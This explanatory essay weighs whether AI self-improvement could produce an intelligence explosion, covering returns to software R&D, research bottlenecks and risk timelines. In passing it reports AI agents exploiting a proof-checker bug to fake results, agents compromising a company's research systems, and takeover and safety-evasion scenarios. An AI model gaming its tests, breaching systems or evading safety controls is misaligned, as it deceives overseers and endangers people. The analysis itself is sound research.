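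Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents further estimates from computer chess and other kinds of software, and Eth and Davidson rely heavily on its results. Ho and Whitfill added language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Davidson and Houlden chose a range for their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

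| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Epoch AI | Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Epoch AI | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
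| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the six ranges is entirely above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence "not conclusive", and it is still inconclusive after the later estimates.

Part of the problem is a shortage of data. Epoch AI notes that regular measurements of software research over time are rare, and the fields that have them may not resemble the development of leading AI models. Researchers also have to guess how much effort went into each advance, usually by counting people. In recent years AI has done some of the work, so this count misses part of the effort and makes *r* look too high.

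Growing computing power may have inflated the estimates much more, since it helped past researchers find better algorithms, including some that work only at a larger scale. Eth and Davidson put *r* at 1 to 4 on the historical record, then cut it to 0.5 to 2 because the chips stay fixed in the loop they consider. The 1-to-4 range already included upward adjustments for new abilities and for improvements made after the main training, each of which they thought might double *r*. They based all these adjustments on judgment rather than measurement.

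Many of the estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power a finished model uses, but most of the data concerns the computing power needed to train one. Tadepalli relies mainly on the cost of running models, but his source covers a small set of models over a short period. He considers efficiency growth of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year plausible. With the same growth in staff, that range means *r* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3.

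Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI does all the research. In his model, AI can do a growing share of research tasks but never quite all. The loop then speeds up indefinitely only if AI becomes more efficient at its share of the tasks and that share grows fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace. If the share grows without efficiency gains, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each gets less computing power.

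He estimates the returns for the growing share at 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1, so he expects efficiency to be the tighter limit. He derives the figure from METR's time horizon, assuming that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research that people still do. If AI is improving more slowly at research messier than METR's tasks, the true figure is lower.

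Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading that figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The growth rate of efficiency mattered most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. This evidence doesn't show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

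### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. This is a stronger claim than that *r* is above 1. He gives five reasons to doubt it and argues that its supporters have not answered them.

Thorstad's best-supported reason is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He also cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) on Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold, so keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research. If AI research is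 similar, each improvement in AI will take more work than the last.

Further progress will probably get harder, but the loop can still speed up. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 59% more work than the one before but 21% less time. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, objects that research output can grow faster than the difficulty of further progress. Thorstad himself notes that many defenders of the hypothesis build diminishing returns into their models.

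Moore's law illustrates the objection. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled 21 to 22 times from 1971 to 2014. Effort grew 18-fold, a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of capacity, an *r* of about 5. Eth and Davidson's estimates for hardware are similar, at about 7 over the long run and 5 for AI chips. Moore's law is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find, yet its *r* is far above 1. Chip progress didn't run away, because better chips did not produce more chip engineers, and companies had to hire and train them at the usual pace.

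AI systems that do research would be much easier to multiply than human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run at least the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Better software would enlarge that workforce without new chips. At Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, it would grow a hundredfold in five years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

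Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. A single step that can't be sped up can therefore stop the acceleration. But research ten times as fast would still make a decade of progress in a year, and AI may later learn to do the slow step. As Chan and colleagues report, Davidson and three other economists found in 2026 that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Nobody has measured which steps in AI research will take longest to automate, so this finding shows only that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion.

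He also expects physical constraints to slow growth, and again points to chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates too much heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in hardware, but they matter less to a loop that improves software on existing chips. Software has limits too, but we can't tell how far away they are just from knowing that they exist.

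Thorstad's fourth argument is that growth in computing power is a poor measure of growth in intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modeling, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

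The philosopher Toby Ord replies in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the shape of such a curve depends on the scale. Chess skill can be measured by rating or by odds against an opponent, and neither scale is the true one. Ratings are logarithmic, so a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains 40 points a year improves linearly by rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold every decade.

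Counting AI researchers avoids the choice of scale, but Ord points out that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labor, which may not be an explosion of intelligence. Tadepalli notes that the usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe. With an *r* above 1 for efficiency, a company could have a billion AI researchers who still can't find the idea they need.

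Thorstad's remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

Another commenter on the same forum post, though, argues that economic growth has accelerated over most of history, so further acceleration would not be extraordinary. But growth in the richest countries has not kept accelerating over the past century, which weakens the historical argument. One explanation is that people stopped having more children as they got richer, which broke the link between more output and more minds to produce ideas. AI would restore that link, because a company that earns more can run more AI researchers. That makes renewed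 acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude.

Thorstad is therefore right that nobody has established the singularity hypothesis, but his reasons are much weaker against a shorter burst of progress. The abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly says that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities enough in a short time to matter for safety.

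### How long one round takes

The formula for *r* treats improvement as continuous. In practice, researchers have to find a better method, use it to build a model, and deploy that model before it can help with the next round. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it limits how explosive the loop can become.

Suppose each round takes three months. By any given date, AI has been through only a finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, so its capability is finite too, however large the gains are. For growth to become infinite by some date, two things have to be true:

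- The lengths of all the rounds, added together, come to a finite time.
- The gains, added together, grow without limit.

Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on meet the first condition, because they never add up to more than four years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on don't meet it. AI would complete 30 of them in just under four years, but their total length grows without limit, so there is no date by which AI would have completed infinitely many. Larger gains can't make up for failing the first condition.

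No real loop will reach infinity, but this result matters in practice because rounds probably have a minimum length. Some rounds take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its own instructions or tools, but Ord expects these changes to soon stop producing gains unless the model itself improves. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and developing new ways of making chips can take decades.

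With a first doubling of twelve months and *r* = 1.5, the seventh doubling should take three months. If training a model still takes three months by then, later doublings can't keep speeding up as predicted unless companies shorten training runs or get more than one doubling from each. Eth and Davidson think companies could shorten them. For example, if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

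A minimum length for each round rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. If rounds shortened to a minimum of one month and each doubled efficiency, efficiency would then grow about 4,000-fold a year. Ord expects AI progress to accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar result with a number modeled on the reproduction number of a disease. It compares how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder that improvement makes further progress. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle to the next. If it is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much research effort a company adds. As research gets harder, the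 number can fall below 1 again, ending the acceleration.

On this account, rapid progress does not show that AI is amplifying its own improvement, because more chips or staff could speed up research while the reproduction number stays below 1. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed over a year is weak evidence of runaway self-improvement, even if AI caused most of the change. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can settle whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached. Regular reports of how long each round of improvement takes would at least show whether the rounds are getting shorter.

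### A runaway, a finite jump or a fading loop

A self-improvement loop could turn out in three ways. In a runaway, each doubling comes faster than the last through many orders of magnitude. In a finite jump, AI makes several years of progress in much less time and then slows down, perhaps because *r* falls below 1 or the rounds can't get any shorter. In a fading loop, *r* is below 1 from the start and each doubling takes longer than the last.

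Even self-improvement that slows down over time can be fast at first. Once AI does all the research, the sudden increase in the number of researchers could greatly shorten the first doubling of efficiency. Eth and Davidson consider a case where *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They compare that with the present yearly improvement in leading systems from software and hardware combined.

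Over longer periods, the value of *r* makes an enormous difference. This table again assumes that the first doubling takes one year, and that *r* stays constant.

| Gain in software efficiency | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A thousandfold | 4.4 years | 10 years | 53 years |
| A millionfold | 4.8 years | 20 years | About 1,100 years |

The first premise of the doom argument, that AI will become extremely powerful, doesn't require self-improvement to keep speeding up. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne allow a few thousand years for it to come true, and even the slowest case in the table produces a millionfold gain within that time without any new chips. Self-improvement can therefore slow down without stalling, though it could stall if the limits of software are close. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could rise 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that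 of the first AI that can do all AI research before reaching those limits, but this is very uncertain. Nobody knows whether efficiency gains alone could produce superintelligence, or how large they would need to be.

Some versions of the danger require something close to runaway self-improvement. To seize power before anyone notices what it can do, an AI would have to improve in what Bostrom calls a fast takeoff, over minutes, hours or days. Thorstad's doubts and Ord's result on the length of each round of self-improvement count most heavily against these versions.

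A finite jump in capabilities would be enough for a slower version of the doom argument. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that self-improvement compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates is roughly the difference between GPT-4 and the systems that proved major mathematical conjectures in 2026. A jump of that size from AGI might still fall short of superintelligence, but it would leave people much less time to find out what the new systems could do.

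## What could hold back automated AI research

How far AI can improve itself depends on how much of AI research it can do and how quickly the remaining work can go. In 2026 the leading companies published detailed figures on their own research, which are the best evidence of how much of that research AI already does.

### How much of the work AI does now

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few percent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

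OpenAI reports that by mid-August its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once.

AI has improved fastest at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training runs.

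Agents have also run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

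The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. These comparisons favored the models, because every human choice had gone badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

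Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what they expected to limit automated AI research. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers named computing power as a limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Those at companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often thought AI would need a conceptual breakthrough.

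Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, so the counts indicate which obstacles researchers worry about, but not how common each worry is. The interviews also took place before agents wrote most of the code at these companies.

### Share of the work and speed of progress

If AI does 80% of the work, research does not become five times as fast. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a project's working time *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone. Then

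speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1 / (0.7 + 0.03) = 1.37 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law.

AI also does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes count as four years of output, but they did not advance Anthropic's research by four years.

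Most estimates of AI's overall effect on productivity come from asking people. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew of a trial in early 2025 in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up.

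METR's estimate that AI made developers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast comes from a repeat of that trial. METR (2026) says that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed many of those who gain most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably measure working time when people ran several agents at once. It thinks the real speed-up is probably larger than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

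OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments. As AI takes over some tasks, researchers spend more time on the tasks it can't yet do, and those tasks increasingly limit how fast research advances.

### Experiments

Automated researchers can think faster than people, but they still have to wait for experiments. If half of research time goes to running experiments and everything else becomes 100 times faster, research as a whole goes only about twice as fast.

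| Share of time spent running experiments | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

AI experiments are slow because researchers usually have to train models to find out whether a method works, and a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three uses of computing power that could each become a bottleneck: running automated researchers, running their experiments, and training the next model. If a company's stock of chips is fixed, running more automated researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

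The best reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments, just as a better choice of drugs would mean fewer failed trials.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to measure how far researchers can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is roughly the percentage by which companies increase their computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the available computing power caps research effort, however many researchers a company adds.

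The table shows what different elasticities would mean if a company had 100 times as many researchers and the same computing power, assuming that both matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 100 times as many researchers | Maximum with any number of researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 35 times | No maximum |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 300 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
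| 0 | No increase | No increase |

Whitfill and Wu get 2.58 from one model and about zero from another because they measure computing differently in each. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on people. The first model uses computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies spent a larger share on it as its relative price fell, as they would if it could replace researchers. The second model uses the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest AI models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. By this measure, companies were spending a larger share on computing even as it got more expensive, as though they couldn't do without it.

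Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the model that counts experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. The 2.58 fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power in another way. As the table shows, though, an elasticity just below 1 would still leave room for a very large increase in research effort.

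All of the data also concerns human researchers. An AI would get more useful experiments out of the same chips if it could predict from much smaller trials how a method would work at full size. OpenAI's researchers each ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the record does not show whether AI helps researchers learn more from the same amount of computing power.

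### Scoring

A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that do better on its tests, so it improves only what those tests measure. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. Models are already reaching top scores on new benchmarks faster and faster. Above human level, testers have no human answers to compare with, and nobody knows how to build a practical test of general intelligence in that range.

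A test's small error rate matters more as real improvements get rarer. Suppose a test passes every real improvement and 5% of useless changes. If 100 out of 1,000 proposed changes are real improvements, it passes those 100 and 45 useless ones, so 31% of the changes it passes are useless. If only 10 are real, it passes those 10 and about 50 useless ones, and the useless share rises to 83%.

Agents also find ways to score well without doing the task. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the simulation think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they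 had been able to punish it or call in a person.

Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated accidents. Testing the general abilities of advanced AI takes large, complicated software, which leaves room for many bugs. An automated laboratory with thousands of agents could therefore fill up with false results after one agent finds a flaw in the laboratory's tests.

Using AI to judge the work does not yet solve the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a test in which twelve leading models rated 1,099 research proposals and were consistently too optimistic. In another study, automated reviewers that read only the papers rated the best AI agent's work as highly as the average human submission to a major conference. Reviews that also covered the code and data behind the papers showed that this rating was too generous.

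The same survey describes a more encouraging case, in which a system ran the later rounds of training for a model with 30 billion weights. It worked for several weeks without human help and placed 8th out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its score on an outside test stayed flat. It then treated a high internal score as a warning sign. Such a system can therefore correct for a misleading test, but this one needed a second, independent test to do so.

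Progress is easier to measure in AI research than in most fields, because researchers can easily measure whether training runs faster or a model predicts unseen text better. An automated research loop could make real progress on these measures for a long time, but it might not get better at much else.

### Practice in the real world

Even with plenty of chips and sound tests, AI might improve mainly at the kind of work that AI companies do. Reed (2026) argues for this in *The Goodhart Singularity*, which takes its name from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. The argument runs:

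1. AI becomes good at the tasks it can practice.
2. For most tasks outside programming, AI companies don't have the data needed for practice.
3. They can't produce that data by simulation.
4. Therefore, automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence in other fields. AI will first have to do real work in those fields and learn from the results.

Current models are very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder, which supports the claim that skill takes practice. Reed also cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for reinforcement learning. One of its engineers spends about a week fixing a single weakness in a leading model, which would make little sense if skills carried over easily from one task to another. But Astra, released four months after Reed's essay, usually needed fewer actions than people to learn the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.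 AI could also speed up the work of fixing weaknesses, since a million AI engineers could build a million practice tasks in a week if they had real problems to base them on.

Reed mainly argues that they wouldn't have those problems. Programmers left billions of lines of actual work in the form of code, while executives left mostly advice and commentary. Training a model to run a company on such text is like training AlphaZro on chess commentary instead of games. A more efficient learning method doesn't help if there are no examples to learn from. Reed's argument is convincing for running a company, or for choosing which drone design would help Ukraine most. It is less convincing for drafting contracts or preparing tax returns, where the work is also text, though much of it is private. AI companies can also collect new records by selling agents to businesses that agree to share their data,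 and Reed expects them to take this slow route.

Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. First, an AI that practices in a simulation can't tell whether it has improved at the real task. He says that on SWE-bench, a standard programming test, the people responsible for the software would reject almost half of the programs that automatic graders accept. Second, some of the necessary facts don't exist yet. For example, customers won't decide how to respond to a new product until someone offers it to them. This is a serious obstacle in business, politics and war, but it matters much less where known physical laws determine the result, as in much of engineering.

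If AI could learn a new job as quickly as a person, it wouldn't need to practice every job in advance. Reed replies that automated researchers in a data center couldn't develop such a learning method without testing it on a varied set of real problems, like those that shaped human learning as it evolved. But people can learn chess and tax law, which played no part in human evolution. Learning methods can be tested in a data center on games, mathematics and software, though nobody knows whether these are varied enough.

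The argument is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay uneven for long. It applies least to AI research, because AI companies have complete records of that work and can do more of it whenever they like. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he expects the world to look very different in fifty years.

### Friction inside a company

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI already helps improve itself. But he expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because more and more of the gain gets lost as companies add agents and computing power.

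Some of the loss comes from agents being able to optimize only narrow targets. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many methods work together without damaging abilities the number doesn't measure. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later rounds of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He compares today's excitement to that around AutoML, a set of techniques for designing neural networks automatically, which never changed his work as a doctoral student. The comparison is limited, since AutoML programs mostly searched through options people had listed, while agents can rewrite any part of the code.

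Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can keep 30 or 40 busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. That limit would disappear if AI chose the tasks well, but copies of the same model would still tend to have the same ideas. Tadepalli represents this duplication by making the rate of progress proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. A hundred times as much effort makes progress a hundred times as fast if λ is 1, but only ten times as fast if λ is 0.5. Companies could reduce the duplication by using different models or giving agents different starting points.

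People also still control budgets and check AI's work. Company leaders decide which projects get chips, and Lambert doubts they will let AI spend billions of dollars on experiments without supervision. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can read it. Claude now reviews every change too, but Anthropic calculated that these reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

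Safety measures also slow research. On July 20, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. In August it required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, and the number of chips assigned to Astra in the affected training work fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved much of the spare capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the restrictions held back OpenAI's research as a whole much less than they held back Astra.

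This friction makes an explosion within days or weeks less likely. It is weaker evidence for linear progress over several years, because companies can remove bottlenecks as they find them and have strong commercial reasons to. METR's estimate that the speed of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled also counts against Lambert's forecast, at least for its first year.

### Limits on closed loops

Some theoretical work suggests that AI can't improve itself indefinitely from its own output. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes a paper by Tom Schaul, which argues that a closed system can master any ability if three conditions hold:

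- The feedback is informative and matches the real goal.
- The system's experience is varied enough.
- The system has enough capacity, such as memory and computing power.

Bad tests violate the feedback condition, and model collapse violates the variety condition because rare material disappears. In another paper in the survey, Hector Zenil argues that self-training must degrade a model if the share of outside information shrinks toward zero.

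One experiment shows a mild form of this. Models from three companies criticized and revised their own answers for ten rounds without any outside check. New information per round fell by 55%, and the models increasingly just reworded their earlier answers. A single outside check in the third round got them making progress again.

Another result is that, under certain assumptions, no finite amount of self-modification lets a system compute kinds of things that it couldn't compute in principle before. AI could still improve greatly within this limit. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess while remaining an ordinary computer program, and a superintelligence could be an ordinary program too.

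Closed loops have limits, but no company has to run one. Proof checkers, software tests and laboratory experiments can all give a model new information. Chen and colleagues report that nobody has worked out how little outside information would be enough.

An automated research loop could pass every outside check and keep improving at something that no longer matters, because the checks don't show whether the question is still worth asking. In one study, agents with records of earlier failed attempts made faster progress, but the records sometimes kept them from trying a different approach.

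Anthropic replies that AI research depends less on inspired choices than people think, because most progress comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It acknowledges that important new ideas come along every few years, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If present methods have a limit, AI that is good only at gradual improvement would help researchers reach it sooner, but people would then have to find the next idea.

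### Which bottlenecks would stop progress

| Bottleneck | Likely effect | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments | Slows progress | More chips, or reliable predictions from small trials |
| Scoring | Stops progress at abilities that nobody can judge | Independent tests and real outcomes |
| Real-world practice | Confines rapid progress to some fields | Wide use of AI, or faster learning on the job |
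| Friction in companies | Slows progress | Better automated checks and management |
| Lack of outside information | Stops a fully closed loop | Any steady source of reliable feedback |

A shortage of experiments would slow research but not stop it. Even if extra AI researchers added nothing, companies could continue at roughly the pace human researchers would manage with the same chips. Thorough human checking would also slow progress without stopping it.

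Scoring AI's work is the bottleneck most likely to cause a stall near the human level. People can correct a bad test as long as they can recognize better work, so trouble would start when neither people nor AI could recognize it. That point may be far above human ability in mathematics and software, but close to it in business or politics, where results come slowly.

These bottlenecks will therefore most likely make progress uneven, with AI far ahead of people in software, mathematics and parts of AI research, and much closer to them in fields where feedback is slow. This would keep AI short of superintelligence only if AI also failed to use its lead in software and research to develop better ways of learning from scarce feedback, and current evidence doesn't show that it would fail.

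## Whether the danger ends if AGI is late or stalls at human level

Humanity could still be in danger even if AGI comes late and AI stalls short of superintelligence, because the doom argument gives no date and does not require superintelligence. An AGI that arrives in 2070 might still do enormous harm. So might an AI that is far better than people at software but only as good as them at business and politics, even though it would not be a superintelligence.

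### What a delay changes

Over the few thousand years that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider, a delay of decades makes little difference by itself. Suppose powerful AI has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year once it exists. Over 3,000 years, that adds up to a 95% chance. If the AI arrives fifty years late, the chance over the remaining 2,950 years is still 94.8%. But if people use those fifty years to find ways of cutting the yearly risk to 0.01%, the total falls to about 26%. Nearly all the benefit of the delay in this example comes from what people do with the time. Real risk would not stay constant, and much of it might come in the first few years after AGI.

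A delay matters more to someone asking about a shorter period. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its estimate from four chances: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that it is misaligned (*p*₃), and that, if it is well aligned, it still resists correction (*p*₄). Then

P(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Anyone using the formula also has to state a time horizon. In the expert forecasts described earlier, AGI has about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. If *p*₁ takes those values and the other probabilities stay the same, the risk by 2100 is twice the risk by 2050. Two people who agree about when AGI will come can therefore give very different probabilities of doom if they use different time horizons.

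Researchers could use the extra decades to learn how to give AI safe goals, as in Häggström's example of a delay until 2070, or to build better tools for detecting and disabling AI with dangerous goals. Governments could train inspectors and negotiate treaties, which is slow work. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima.

Governments could also agree to ban the most dangerous research. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see three obstacles to a ban: many people don't believe that AI threatens humanity's survival, companies and governments want the benefits, and anyone who stops alone lets rivals get ahead. The philosophers consider accidents one of the more plausible ways past these obstacles, because a disaster that AI clearly caused could convince people of the danger and prompt governments to act together. If AGI comes late,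 there is more time for such accidents while AI is still too weak to destroy everyone. But none of the past accidents they discuss, such as Chernobyl, has held back a technology for anywhere near a thousand years.

Delay can also make a ban harder. As people build AI into their work and private lives, they have more to lose by giving up further development. Good safety work may even remove the pressure for a ban. In one scenario the philosophers describe, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans the research, and later a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity.

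How much a delay helps also depends on its cause. If AGI is late because researchers lack one crucial idea, chips will probably keep improving. At the long-run rate of 1.5-fold a year, a dollar would buy about 190,000 times as much computing power after thirty years. Once somebody found the idea, companies could run huge numbers of AGI systems almost immediately, and people might get less warning than if AGI had come in 2030. A shortage of chips would cause a safer delay. The first AGI systems would be few and expensive, and safety researchers could study systems close to AGI for years, although methods that work on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones.

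Late arrival still affects what to do now. A government that expects AGI within two years has to rely mostly on existing agencies and safety methods, while one that expects it in thirty can fund basic research and train people who are still at school. Since forecasts run from 2027 to after 2050, it makes sense to prepare for both. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that we would have to do very little if AI hit a true technical plateau, because nobody could build the dangerous systems. Late arrival would still require preparation, and people who treat a distant date as a reason not to prepare give up most of what they could have gained from the delay.

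### Very many systems at human level

AI that stalls at human level would still become common. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use "supernumerosity" to mean the danger posed by the number of AI systems rather than their intelligence. They imagine millions of human-level AIs controlling large parts of the economy and weapons systems, and suggest that strategic competition between these AIs and people could destroy humanity.

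Human-level AGI could quickly become numerous. If developers could run 1,000 copies of the first AGI and used the present tenfold yearly growth in effective compute to run more, they would have 100 million copies after five years. The starting figure is only an illustration, and it is much lower than Chan and colleagues' estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

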